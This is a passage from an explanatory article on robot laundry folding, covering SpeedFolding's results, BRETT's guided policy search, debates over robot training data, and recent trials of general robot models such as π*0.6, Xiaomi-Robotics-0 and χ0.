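- In a *pick-and-place*, one arm moves a corner or sleeve that has landed on top of the garment, while the other arm presses the cloth down.
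- In a *drag*, both arms pull the garment across the table, so that friction straightens out a sleeve or corner caught underneath.

The network also chooses where to grip. For each pixel and each of 20 gripper angles, it estimates how much a grip there would help. The best position for one gripper depends on the other's, so the network samples promising grips and scores them in pairs. It considers only places the arms can reach, which addresses the main cause of failure in 2011.

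The robot takes a new picture after each movement and repeats the cycle until the network classifies the garment as smooth enough to fold. Earlier systems measured smoothness by the area the cloth covered, but a garment can cover nearly its full area and still have wrinkles that spoil the fold.

For the folding, a user supplies an outline of the garment with fold lines drawn on it. The program fits this outline to the garment in the picture. For each fold line, it calculates two grip points on the part to fold over and their mirror images on the other side of the line. Both arms then carry the cloth across together.

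The researchers trained the network on a single T-shirt. People spent an hour marking suitable movements on 600 pictures of the crumpled shirt. The robot then practised on its own for 16 hours, making 2,200 movements and picking up and dropping the shirt to crumple it again. Its reward rose with the area the shirt covered and with the network's confidence that it was smooth. Finally, people spent three hours relabelling 1,500 copied examples to include more of the rarer movements, which brought the total to 4,300 training examples.

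### Results by garment

Avigal and colleagues ran 15 trials for each combination of garment and method, with at most ten movements per trial. Three reviewers voted on whether each fold succeeded.

| Garment and folding method | Smoothing movements (average) | Success rate | Cycle time | Folds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt from training, fold lines | 3.0 | 93 percent | 117 s | 31 |
| T-shirt from training, fling and first fold combined | 1.8 | 93 percent | 88 s | 41 |
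| T-shirt from training, "two-second fold" | 3.0 | 53 percent | 182 s | 20 |
| Unfamiliar T-shirt, fold lines | 4.8 | 80 percent | 176 s | 20 |
| Towel, fold lines | 1.7 | 87 percent | 68 s | 53 |

The headline result, 30 to 40 garments an hour with 93 percent success, is for the shirt used to train the network. With a T-shirt of a different colour and stiffness, the rate fell to 20 an hour. The quickest method also requires the shirt's measurements. The robot often lost its grip at the first step of the "two-second fold", a well-known trick for folding shirts by hand.

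The robot folded the towel faster than any shirt, as expected for a plain rectangle. Although the towel was new to the robot, the researchers had to add 20 pictures of smooth towels to the network's training data and retrain it, because it at first failed to recognise a flat towel as smooth.

These cycle times include failed attempts, assuming that each takes as long as a successful one. A successful attempt took 59 seconds, which gives an average of 68 seconds per folded towel. If failed attempts had taken twice as long, the average would have been about 77 seconds.

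### What made the difference

Avigal and colleagues compare SpeedFolding with earlier systems, including the 2010 towel folder, which they say managed three to six folds an hour. The 2010 robot was slower than that, averaging 1,478 seconds per towel, or about 2.4 towels an hour. SpeedFolding folds towels about 22 times as fast. But if KHSU's report of a minute and a half per towel is right, SpeedFolding handled only about a third more towels per hour than Berkeley's PR2 did by 2015.

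Faster perception accounts for part of the 22-fold gain. SpeedFolding's network took 126 milliseconds to choose a movement, so smoothing a towel took less than a second of computing time. Without the ten minutes it spent finding corners, the 2010 robot would have taken about 15 minutes per towel instead of 25, making it 1.7 times as fast. The other changes must then account for a factor of about 13. This split is rough because it relies on Abbeel's estimate of five minutes per corner.

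Those other changes include a different robot and fewer, different movements. Flinging also made perception easier. The 2010 robot had to find two adjacent corners while the towel hung in folds, whereas SpeedFolding can grip any two suitable points, fling the towel open and then see its outline from above.

A version of the system that could only fling increased the area the shirt covered about as well as the full version, but it took longer to get the shirt smooth enough to fold, or never managed it. Flinging thus seems to do most of the spreading, while the other movements deal with whatever is still folded over or tucked under. The researchers did not test a version without flings, so we don't know how many seconds flinging saved.

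The effect of needing fewer movements is easier to measure. A version of the network that chose its two grips separately needed 5.1 smoothing movements for the training shirt instead of 3.0. Its successful folds took 134 seconds instead of 109, or about 12 seconds for each extra movement. The same calculation for the unfamiliar T-shirt gives 18 seconds.

At 12 to 18 seconds each, the towel's 1.7 smoothing movements would take 20 to 31 of its 59 seconds. The robot would have spent the other 28 to 39 seconds mostly on folding the flattened towel, which is considered the easy part. LG's home robot took about as long in 2026 with a towel that a person had laid out. Better perception and better flings could therefore have saved SpeedFolding at most about half of the 59 seconds.

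### Comparing results between laboratories

SpeedFolding's tests suggest that results from one laboratory may not carry over to another. Avigal and colleagues also ran FlingBot, an earlier system for smoothing cloth, using its developers' trained network. The developers had reported that it spread garments to 80 percent of their full area in about three flings. On the YuMi it never reached 80 percent, because the grippers often failed to catch the cloth. Avigal and colleagues attribute this to differences in the physical set-up. SpeedFolding's performance might drop as much with another laboratory's robot, table and towels.

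Its own set-up made the task easier. The robot worked on one garment at a time, so it never had to separate a towel from a heap. A thin sponge mattress on the table let the grippers reach under the cloth, and the PR2 of 2011 had a similar foam surface. The researchers also left out trials that ended early because of an error in planning the arms' movements, although those failures would take up time in a laundry. The towel's success rate of 87 percent comes from only 15 trials, 13 of them successful, and is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 62 to 96 percent.

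The standard for a good fold also varies. Hackaday judged SpeedFolding's garments too untidy for an ordinary clothes shop, although the three reviewers had passed most of them. A neater fold usually takes longer, so two laboratories can report different speeds because one accepts sloppier work.

*Center Direction Network for Grasping Point Localization on Cloths* (2024) notes that the lack of standard benchmarks makes methods hard to compare, and introduces a dataset of 8,000 real and 12,000 synthetic images of towels. Researchers can use it to compare how well programs find a place to grip, but not how quickly a robot folds.

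Neither Berkeley system has a reported human time for the same towels, so we can't calculate its speed relative to a person's. The closest figure is in Michigan Public's *The fastest ever laundry-folding robot is here* (2022), which cites a dry cleaning company's estimate that a person needs about 20 minutes to fold an average load. At 30 to 40 garments an hour, SpeedFolding would fold 10 to 13 in that time. It used a type of robot that cost about $58,000.

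Newer robots are also hard to compare with SpeedFolding. The 2026 Xiaomi robot needed about 50 seconds per towel, 18 fewer than SpeedFolding, and it also took each towel from a tray and put it aside afterwards. But the two tests used different towels, required different numbers of folds and had different criteria for success, so the 18-second difference is a poor measure of four years' progress.

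## BRETT and the amount of practice a robot needs

SpeedFolding's network trained on one T-shirt for 16 hours. Seven years earlier, another Berkeley robot, BRETT (the Berkeley Robot for the Elimination of Tedious Tasks), learned to screw a cap onto a bottle in 288 five-second attempts, or 24 minutes. BRETT was a PR2, like the robot that folded towels in 2010. A method that needs less practice or demonstration data to reach a given performance has higher *sample efficiency*. Sample efficiency matters a lot for towels because a robot that takes a minute to fold each one gets only 60 attempts an hour to learn from.

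In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) taught BRETT to hang a coat hanger on a rack, put a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle. The rack, cube, nail or bottle could be anywhere within a range of 10 to 20 centimetres in each direction.

A single neural network processed the camera images and controlled the arm. Twenty times a second, it took in an image and the arm's joint angles and speeds, then output a torque (a turning force) for each of the seven joints. Its first layers reduced the image to the positions of 32 visual features, such as the left pole of the clothes rack, and its last layers calculated the torques from those positions and the joint data. The network had about 92,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers.

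The simplest way to train such a network is trial and error. A program varies the parameters at random, runs the robot, and keeps the variations that score best. But each attempt yields only one score, which doesn't show which movements lowered it. According to Levine and colleagues, methods of this general kind work poorly with more than about 100 parameters.

### Guided policy search

BRETT learned by *guided policy search*, in which simple controllers learn the task first and the network learns from them. The procedure has five steps:

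1. **Try the task with the object in a known position.** BRETT held the bottle in its left gripper, so the program could calculate the bottle's position from the left arm's joints. For each of several positions, a separate controller moved the right arm. At every moment t, it computed the torques as K_t × state + k_t, plus a little random noise. The state is a list of 14 to 32 numbers describing the arm, the object and their speeds.
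2. **Fit a simple local model.** From the recorded attempts, the program estimated how the torques at each moment changed the state: next state ≈ A_t × state + B_t × torques + c_t. This straight-line approximation holds only near the movements that the robot has just tried.
3. **Improve the controllers.** The program used the model to calculate new values of K_t and k_t that lower the cost, a number that measures mainly how far the gripper is from where it should be. It limited each change so that the arm stayed where the model was still roughly right.
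4. **Train the network to reproduce the controllers' torques.** The network had to do this from the camera image and the arm's readings, without the object's position.
5. **Make the controllers and the network agree, and repeat.** The program penalised each controller for choosing torques that differed from the network's, and doubled the penalty at moments when they differed more than average. BRETT then tried the task again with the revised controllers.

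In mathematical terms, the method minimises the controllers' expected cost under the constraint that they and the network choose the same torques.

The last step is included because a network that only copies good movements can still fail. A small error takes the arm into a state that none of the controllers reached, so the network has no example to follow and its next error is likely to be larger. The penalty draws the controllers towards the states that the network will reach, so that its training examples cover them. Only the controllers moved the arm during training, so the robot never had to run a half-trained network.

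### Why it needs fewer attempts

Suppose the gripper ends up one centimetre to the left of the bottle, and the recorded attempts show that 0.1 newton-metres more torque at the elbow, halfway through the movement, shifts the gripper half a centimetre to the right. The program can then calculate that it needs 0.2 newton-metres more. Plain trial and error would find this correction only by chance, among thousands of changes that do nothing or make matters worse.

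The method also gets more data from each attempt. A five-second attempt at 20 commands a second gives 100 examples of how the arm responds to torques, and 100 images for which a controller can supply the right torques. The 288 attempts with the bottle therefore produced about 28,800 examples of each kind, whereas plain trial and error would have produced 288 scores.

Levine and colleagues compared the methods in simulation, using much smaller networks with a few hundred parameters. In one test, a three-link snake had to learn to swim. With one older method, it swam half a metre after 4,000 attempts, and with another it swam 2.1 metres after 3,000. With guided policy search, it swam such distances after far fewer attempts. These results are only roughly comparable with BRETT's, since the simulated networks received the state directly and did not have to interpret images.

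BRETT's network also received some visual training before the robot learned any task. The robot moved the object around in its gripper and recorded roughly 1,000 images, and the network learned to predict the object's position from them. Its first layer came from a network that other researchers had trained to classify photographs.

### BRETT's results

| Task | Training attempts | Success at trained positions | Success at new positions | Success in changed surroundings |
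|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 156 | 100 percent of 18 | 100 percent of 24 | 100 percent of 18 |
| Shape-sorting cube | 171 | 96 percent of 27 | 92 percent of 36 | 88 percent of 40 |
| Toy hammer | 240 | 91 percent of 45 | 87 percent of 60 | 78 percent of 60 |
| Bottle cap | 288 | 89 percent of 27 | 83 percent of 12 | 63 percent of 40 |

For the tests in the last column, Levine and colleagues added clutter, hung clothes on the rack, or stood the cube on a table instead of in the gripper. The small drop from trained to new positions shows that the network had not just memorised a few movements, though some of the samples are small. The bottle cap's 83 percent, for example, is 10 successes out of 12, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 98 percent. The policies did poorly when the background changed drastically, or when another object stood right beside the target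 or partly hid it.

Training vision and movement together worked much better than training them separately. In one comparison, the network first learned to locate the object and then passed the estimated position to the layers that controlled the arm, much as the 2010 towel folder found a corner before reaching for it. The estimates were off by about a centimetre, but several of the tasks allowed an error of only a few millimetres. This version never got the block into the cube, and it succeeded at the hammer task in 18 percent of trials with new positions and grips.

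Press accounts gave BRETT's learning time as ten minutes or three hours. According to Engadget's *Robot learns skills through trial and error, like you do*, the robot needs ten minutes if someone specifies where the movement starts and stops, and three hours if it must work this out itself. Both figures are based on the experiments, but they describe different things. The ten-minute figure covers only the simple controllers, which were trained on other tasks such as stacking toy bricks and threading rings onto a peg. A controller needed only 20 to 25 attempts, but it learned the task for one position of the target. When the researchers moved the peg by two centimetres, a controller trained without such shifts failed all five times.

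The full network, with vision, took three to four hours to train. Levine and colleagues estimate that the robot spent about 15 minutes of this making attempts, and the numbers in the table give 13 to 24 minutes, depending on the task. Most of the rest was computing, which would take less time on a faster computer.

Each of BRETT's training attempts lasted five seconds, on the same type of robot that had needed 25 minutes to fold each towel. BRETT did not have to search through a heap or change its grip, and its small network could respond to each new image within a twentieth of a second.

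### Why the method does not extend to towels

Each of BRETT's policies could do one task, with one rigid object held in one or a few ways. Learning to screw on a bottle cap didn't help the robot hang up a coat hanger, although both tasks could start from the same kind of vision training. The method also relied on conditions that a towel doesn't meet.

The program had to know the full state during training. It could get a bottle's position from the gripper that held it, but a gripper holding a towel reveals only the position of the part between its fingers. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that even a freely moving rigid object would require something like motion capture, in which cameras track markers on the object.

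The local model would also become far larger. With 32 numbers for the state and 7 for the torques, it has about 1,300 coefficients for each moment. The coarse grid of 20 by 20 points described earlier needs 2,400 numbers for its positions and speeds, which would raise the count to nearly 5.8 million. Neighbouring points move together, so a model that used this fact could have far fewer coefficients, but someone would have to design it.

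The attempts also had to start from nearly the same state, or the straight-line approximation would not hold. BRETT could return its arms to their starting position, but nobody can crumple a towel the same way twice, and two heaps that differ by one hidden fold may behave quite differently when the robot pulls on them.

SpeedFolding avoided these difficulties by learning much less. Its designers supplied the flings, drags and folds, and the network learned only which movement to use and where to grip. The amount of practice a method needs depends partly on how much its designers have already worked out. Besides its 24 minutes, BRETT needed known object positions, a cost function written for each task and a person to set up the equipment, so the number of attempts somewhat understates what the method required.

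### How much data folding takes today

Most recent folding robots learn by imitation, so nobody has to measure the state of the cloth. A few hundred demonstrations can be enough to get started on one task in one place. Yang, Rong and colleagues (2026) used 640 in *HWAM* to train a two-armed robot to fold a garment that someone had spread out. Their model scored 86 points out of 100, but the score is not a success rate because it includes partial credit for each completed stage. The folds took 49 seconds in the run they illustrate. If the demonstrations lasted about as long, all 640 took nearly nine hours.

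Starting from a crumpled garment is harder. In *ALOE*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a robot take a T-shirt from a basket, flatten it and fold it. They list 150 initial demonstrations, but they also trained on an unspecified amount of additional folding data because the task was so difficult. Imitation alone gave a success rate of 15 percent. Practice on the real robot, with people stepping in to correct its mistakes, raised this to 58.7 percent and added more data in every round. The task therefore requires well over 150 demonstrations. The 110 hours of folding recorded for iFlyBot-VLA amount to nearly 1,500 demonstrations.

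In *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, Figure reports that it taught Helix, a VLA that had been sorting packages, to fold towels by changing only the training data, with the same network and training settings. The robot picked towels from a mixed pile and put back the extras when it had lifted several. This is an advance in method, because the 2010 towel folder needed a program written specially for finding corners. But Figure doesn't give the hours of data, speed or success rate for the towels, so it is unclear whether collecting the data took less work than writing a program would have.

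Generalist AI, another American company, has put most of its effort into data that isn't specific to one task. It trained its GEN-1 model from scratch on half a million hours of recordings. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) explains that these come from people who did manual tasks while wearing "data hands", a pair of pincers that record images and fine movements. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the company then needs about one hour of data from the robot itself for each new task.

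| Project | What the robot learned | Data for the task | Earlier training | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRETT, Levine and colleagues | One task with a rigid object | 156–288 attempts (13–24 minutes) and about 1,000 images | First layer only, from photographs | 83–100 percent at new positions |
| HWAM, Yang and colleagues | Folding a garment already spread out | 640 demonstrations | Video, but no robot data | 86 points out of 100 |
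| ALOE, Yang and colleagues | Taking a T-shirt from a basket, flattening and folding it | 150 demonstrations, an unstated amount of other folding data, and practice | π0.5 | 58.7 percent |
| Robot Olympics, Physical Intelligence | 11 household tasks | Under 9 hours for most tasks | The company's existing model | 52 percent on average |
| Helix, Figure | Picking towels from a pile and folding them | Not stated | Same network design as for packages | Not stated |
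| GEN-1, Generalist AI | Selected manual tasks | About 1 hour of robot data | Half a million hours from people wearing pincers | 99 percent |

The results in the last column are hardly comparable because the tasks and standards differ. The middle columns suggest that general training can replace some of the data for a particular task, so a row with a small number in the third column may have a very large one in the fourth. Generalist AI now claims that a newer model, GEN-1.5, can learn a task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. Even if that holds for many tasks, the model had already learned from far more data before those 12 seconds.

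### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, thinks robots are extremely short of this general data. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a model that learns from text and images. Robots need video combined with their own movements, and the largest such collection Goldberg knew of, made by teleoperation, held about one year's worth. Many robots and operators had gathered it in just under a year. At that rate, he points out, it would take 100,000 years to give a robot as much data as ChatGPT.

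The 100,000-year figure is roughly consistent with Ars Technica's description of language models that train on "trillions of words". A person who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years.

The conclusion depends on two assumptions, that collection continues at one year of data per year and that robots need as much data as language models do. The first is already out of date. Generalist's half a million hours of recordings amount to 57 years, which cuts the gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750. If the largest collection doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years in about 11 years. Goldberg might object that Generalist's recordings show people's movements and not a robot's, but they are closer to what he asks for than ordinary video because the pincers resemble a gripper and record their own movement.

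Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually, and he doesn't mean his 100,000 years as a forecast. He asks how to get the data sooner. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, by his count, but software can't yet recover precise three-dimensional hand movements from two-dimensional images. Simulation produces data easily, but he considers it unreliable for manipulation. He recommends putting robots to work on narrow jobs now, using conventional engineering to make them dependable, and training on the data they record.

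His example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, so he has a stake in this advice. In four years, its machines collected 22 years of data while sorting over 100 million packages. That is 22 times as much data as the teleoperated collection behind his estimate, but nobody claims that it produced a general-purpose robot. The machines performed only a few kinds of task. Goldberg stresses that general-purpose robots need variety in tasks, objects and surroundings, which his headline number does not account for.

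The same figures give some idea of how fast and reliable a robot needs to be to do useful work. They work out to about seven seconds per package, or roughly 500 an hour. Goldberg reports that a machine drops a package a few times an hour and that people then help. Three drops an hour would be a success rate of 99.4 percent. Generalist has also cautioned, according to The Robot Report, that some tasks will need more than 99 percent.

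### The laboratories' scaling results

Generalist AI bases its case against a long wait on *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing. Language models have followed such laws closely enough for companies to plan large investments around them. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* sets out to show that robots follow them too. The company found that the more general training GEN-0, the predecessor of GEN-1, received, the better it performed after learning a particular task. The company also told The Robot Report that performance improved at the same time on every task it tracked without specific training.

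GEN-1 then reached a 99 percent success rate on certain tasks, compared with about 64 percent for the previous model, and worked up to three times as fast. If both gains applied to the same task, and failures took no longer than successes, throughput would rise by a factor of up to about 4.6 (3 × 99 ÷ 64). But the company chose the tasks and measured the results itself. It also changed its algorithms between the two models, so the results don't isolate the effect of the extra data.

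The clothes-folding tests in *HWAM* fit less well with the idea that more general data always helps. All the models learned from demonstrations of the same task. The winner, which had no robot data in its earlier training, scored 86 points, while π0.5, which had a good deal, scored 77. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 scored about 79, but its successor N1.7, with large-scale training on human and simulated data, scored only 59. Yang and colleagues built the winning model, ran the tests and don't give the number of folding trials, so I would not read much into the order of the middle places. The comparison is also not a direct test of a scaling law, which describes one design at several sizes, because these models differ in many other ways. Even so, the size of the training collection would have been a poor basis for choosing a folding robot in these tests.

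Roboticists remain divided over whether data will solve robotics. They held a formal debate on the question at their field's largest research conference in May 2025, later published as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes the view that the field will probably need both data and models, but that it is unsettled which should take the lead. The essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* adds that access to data is changing robotics whichever side is right. Goldberg repeated his argument in a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

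### Can one compare hours with words?

Goldberg measures both kinds of data by the time a person would need to take them in, reading text at 250 words a minute. This is easy to understand, but computers don't read at that speed, and other units give very different answers. The table compares the 13 trillion words with Generalist's half a million hours, assuming six bytes per word and recordings with 30 time steps a second, the rate at which the ALOE robot received its commands.

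| Unit | Text | Generalist's recordings | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 100,000 years | 57 years | Text, about 1,750 times |
| Words or time steps | 13 trillion | 54 billion | Text, about 240 times |
| Computer storage | About 80 terabytes | "Petabytes" (thousands of terabytes) | Recordings, more than 10 times |

By the last measure, the data gap has reversed. That is no more convincing than the 100,000 years, because most of those bytes are pictures of the same table taken a thirtieth of a second apart. A gripper's next position is also usually easier to predict than the next word of a text, because it is close to the last one. We would like to know how much each hour adds to what a model can do, and none of these units measures that.

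The comparison also assumes that a robot starts with no knowledge. A VLA has already learned from text and images what a towel is and what "fold" means, so it needs robot data mainly for the movements. GEN-1 is an exception because Generalist trained it from scratch. The units also don't reflect that a written sentence is complete, while a recording of someone folding a towel usually lacks what the person's hands felt. Brooks objects to learning from video for this reason.

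BRETT's results suggest another reason not to judge training data by its total amount. Its network learned from a few hundred attempts because guided policy search kept shifting the training examples toward situations the network would actually encounter. An hour of a robot recovering from its own bad grip on a towel may be more useful for training than many hours of people who never grip it badly. Generalist's large collection records people's movements, and people make different mistakes from robots.

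For a robot that only has to fold towels, the gap matters less than you would expect from Goldberg's number, because the robot needs less varied training data than a model that answers questions on any subject. The 640 demonstrations in *HWAM* were enough for a fair performance with a garment laid out flat. ALOE's results suggest that heaps of crumpled clothing require considerably more data, including data from practice.

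But more data won't necessarily make the folding faster. A thousand more hours of slow teleoperation would mostly teach a robot to fold slowly in more kinds of situations. Generalist's demonstrators wore pincers instead of operating a robot remotely, and their quicker pace may partly explain GEN-1's speed.

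## Laboratory trials of general robot models that fold laundry

A policy that only imitates its demonstrators can at best match them. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence tried to get past this limit by letting its folding robots practise and scoring them on how quickly they finished. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report in *π*0.6* that two rounds of practice raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50 percent. The second round mainly added speed, because the success rate was already above 90 percent.

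### From camera images to joint movements

The company's folding robot has two arms, each with six joints and a pincer gripper. One camera sits between the arms and another on each wrist. The robot's policy, π*0.6, is a VLA that takes in the three camera images, the current positions of the joints and grippers, and a written instruction such as "fold the T-shirt".

The network first describes the next step of the task in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup" when it is making espresso. It then computes an action chunk for that step, which is a list of target positions for all the joints and both grippers, with 50 targets for each second of movement. Each target has seven numbers per arm, so one second of folding with two arms takes 700 numbers.

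Google's Gemma 3, a general image-and-language model with 4 billion parameters, processes the images and the instruction. A second network with 860 million parameters turns the result into movements. Neither contains a corner-finding program like the one in Berkeley's towel folder, or fold lines like SpeedFolding's. The system learns to handle corners from examples, so the same design can also be used to make coffee and assemble cardboard boxes.

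Physical Intelligence first trained the model on demonstrations of many tasks by many kinds of robot and then on demonstrations of the particular task. For T-shirts and shorts, this produced a reliable but slow policy, which was the starting point for the practice.

### How a penalty per step rewards speed

Physical Intelligence calls its practice method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". The robot folds one garment after another, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. On some tasks, an operator also takes over by remote control when the robot makes a serious mistake.

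The robot receives a reward of −1 for every time step of an attempt except the last, which brings 0 if the garment is properly folded and a large penalty if it isn't. At 50 steps a second, a successful fold scores about −3,000 if it takes 60 seconds and about −2,000 if it takes 40. The robot can therefore improve its score by failing less often or finishing sooner. Without the penalty for failure, it would get the best score by ending the attempt immediately.

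The total doesn't show which movements wasted time, a problem that also makes plain trial and error inefficient. RECAP therefore trains a second network, the *value function*, to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until the garment is folded. It learns from the recorded attempts. At each moment of a successful one, the correct answer is the number of steps left. For a failed one, it learns to predict a very low score.

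The program then compares the predictions at two moments 50 steps apart:

advantage = steps left at the first moment − steps left at the second − 50

If the value function predicts 3,000 remaining steps and then 2,900 one second (50 steps) later, the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in that time, so the advantage is +50. If the second prediction is 2,950 instead, the robot has progressed as expected and the advantage is zero. If a sleeve slips out of the gripper and the second prediction rises to 3,200, the advantage is −250.

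Finally, the program retrains the policy on all the data, adding the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the input. The policy learns to produce both better and worse movements, and when the robot works, the program adds the positive label to get the better ones. For most tasks, the company set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the robot's own data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, only the best 10 percent counted, because the policy already succeeded most of the time and mainly needed to get faster.

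Moon and colleagues ran into difficulty when they trained a policy only on the fastest demonstrations, probably because it had too few examples. RECAP avoids this by keeping the slow attempts and labeling them. It labels each moment separately, so the policy can probably combine a quick start from one attempt with a quick finish from another.

Amin and colleagues tested two other learning methods on the same T-shirt and shorts data. Advantage-weighted regression, which gives poor examples less weight instead of labelling them, had a reasonable success rate, but the robot folded much more slowly than with RECAP. They could keep PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, stable only by making small changes to the policy, and its throughput also fell far short of RECAP's.

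The operators' corrections contribute less to speed. RECAP treats all of them as positive examples, assuming that experts correct the robot well. The corrections help the robot avoid or recover from large mistakes, but taking over mid-fold disrupts the attempt. Operators also struggle to correct a robot that is already nearly as fast as they are. The company used no corrections for T-shirts and shorts.

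### What practice achieved

In the simpler laundry test, the robot had to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, flatten it, fold it and put it on a stack within 200 seconds. Four robots together made 300 attempts in each round of practice. With the 200-second limit, each round took at most 17 robot-hours, or a little over four hours per robot.

The first round brought the success rate above 90 percent, and the second mainly raised throughput. This is good evidence that practice can keep making a robot faster after its success rate has levelled off. Success rates alone would not have shown most of the second round's improvement.

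Some of the 50 percent gain came from fewer failures. For example, if failed attempts took as long as successful ones, raising the success rate from 85 to 95 percent would increase throughput by 12 percent. The average attempt would have to be about a quarter shorter to account for the rest.

The harder test covered 11 kinds of laundry, including towels, jeans and socks. For a consistent measure, Amin and colleagues evaluated the policy on a button-up shirt, one of the most difficult items, and allowed 500 seconds per attempt. The robot learned from 450 attempts of its own and 287 that included corrections. Throughput more than doubled, and the failure rate roughly halved. This was the only task on which the success rate stayed below 90 percent.

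A robot can double its throughput without moving twice as fast, because failing less often also raises throughput. If successful folds take 250 seconds, failed attempts run to the 500-second limit, and the success rate rises from 60 to 80 percent, the average time per folded shirt, including failed attempts, falls from 583 to 375 seconds. Throughput is then about 1.6 times as high, although successful folds are no quicker. To double throughput, the robot would also have to complete successful folds in about a third less time.

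When a trial has a time limit, the success rate depends on speed. Most of the same model's failures at assembling boxes occurred because it ran out of time. A faster policy can therefore succeed more often without handling the cardboard any better.

In another laundry test, the robot folded a single orange T-shirt that started flat on the table, in a position that often led the original policy to fold it incorrectly. A fold counted only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. RECAP can therefore remove a specific mistake, though this test did not require the robot to take the shirt from a basket or flatten it.

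### Comparing the robot with a person

A success rate above 90 percent within 200 seconds means at least 16 garments per hour of robot time, and presumably more. Amin and colleagues write that the robot came close to the speed of their expert data collector, but that person was operating a robot and had to work with its grippers. They don't report how long it takes to fold the same clothes by hand, so these results don't show how the robot's throughput compares with that of a person folding by hand.

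RECAP could in principle make the robot faster than its teleoperator, since the reward keeps rising as the robot speeds up. But the robot explores mostly by repeating what it already does with small random variations. It can find a quicker version of its usual fold this way, though it would be unlikely to invent a fling it had never seen.

During practice, people also have to judge every attempt, set up the next one and sometimes correct the robot. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) object that VLAs trained with such feedback need a lot of data for each task and laborious work to define how they can fail. The first objection is fair, although 600 attempts at folding T-shirts is not a huge number. The second seems to apply less to RECAP, because its value function can recognise lost progress whatever the cause, so nobody has to list the ways folding a shirt can go wrong.

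### The tests at Xiaomi and Kinetix AI

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* reports a rate of 1.2 towels a minute in a test with six different towels, where any attempt that took longer than two minutes counted as a failure. Xiaomi had collected 400 hours of towel demonstrations.

Xiaomi's other real-robot task was taking Lego structures apart and sorting the bricks by colour. Policies that stopped to compute succeeded slightly more often than those that computed while moving, because the moving robots reacted less promptly and gripped less precisely. But the policy with the highest throughput computed while moving, so the best choice depends on whether the goal is to sort the most bricks per hour or to lose the fewest.

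In *χ0*, Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026) at Kinetix AI used far less data. They started from the published version of π0.5 and added about 20 hours of demonstrations for each task. In the easiest task, the robot had to flatten a crumpled T-shirt, fold it and leave it in the middle of the table within 180 seconds. In a harder one, it retrieved garments, folded the T-shirts and passed the collared shirts to another robot, which hung them up.

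The recordings for the T-shirt task averaged 30 seconds, but they include some short clips of corrections, so full demonstrations took longer. The demonstrators were probably still much faster than iFlyBot-VLA's, who averaged four and a half minutes.

Yu and colleagues made three main changes to π0.5:

- They estimated progress differently. RECAP subtracts one prediction from another, and both contain errors. The χ0 system looks at two pictures together and predicts directly how much progress the robot has made between them. People also mark the stages of the task, such as flattening and folding, because similar-looking pictures can occur in different stages.
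- They taught the robot to recover. Operators placed the robot and the garment in typical failed positions, such as a missed grip or a partial drop, and recorded how to continue. The system also smooths the transition between action chunks and trains on mirrored and speeded-up copies of the demonstrations.
- They trained four networks on separate parts of the data and combined them by averaging their parameters. The combined network usually did better than one trained on all the data at once.

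The first change increased throughput most, while the second increased the success rate most but also made the robot retry more often. The two goals can therefore conflict, since a robot that keeps trying to fold a difficult shirt will eventually fold more shirts but spend longer on each one.

Most failures in the T-shirt task occurred during flattening. The robot sometimes reached for the wrong place or repeated the same useless movement, much like the Xiaomi robot that kept flinging a bunched-up towel. Learned models now also do the folding, which SpeedFolding left to a handwritten program, but flattening remains less predictable.

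| Trial | Task | Time limit | Data for the task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π*0.6, simpler laundry | Take a T-shirt or shorts from a basket, flatten, fold and stack | 200 s | Demonstrations and 600 practice attempts | 50 percent more throughput after practice |
| π*0.6, diverse laundry | Fold and stack a button-up shirt | 500 s | Demonstrations, 450 practice attempts and 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled |
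| χ0 | Flatten and fold a crumpled T-shirt; also sort and hang shirts | 180 s for folding | About 20 hours of demonstrations per task | Success rate nearly 250 percent above π0.5's |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Take a towel from a tray, flatten, fold twice and put aside | 120 s | 400 hours of demonstrations | 1.2 towels a minute, against about 1.0 for π0.5 |

The percentages in the last column are large mostly because the starting point was weak. No success rate can exceed 100 percent, so if χ0's was nearly 250 percent higher than π0.5's, π0.5 succeeded in at most about 29 percent of trials. (If the figure means two and a half times as high, the limit is 40 percent.) π0.5 did better in Xiaomi's test, where it folded about a towel a minute. This may be due to the simpler shape of a towel, to 20 times as much training data, or to some other difference between the two laboratories.

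Yu and colleagues also tried other general models, including OpenVLA and X-VLA. These almost never completed the tasks, even after the team trained them on the same robots and adjusted them extensively. Another group might have got better results, but the failures suggest that published success on other tasks is a poor guide to folding. Success rates also depended on the quality of the demonstrations, ranging from 20 to 60 percent with different data and everything else unchanged.

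### How much ten trials can show

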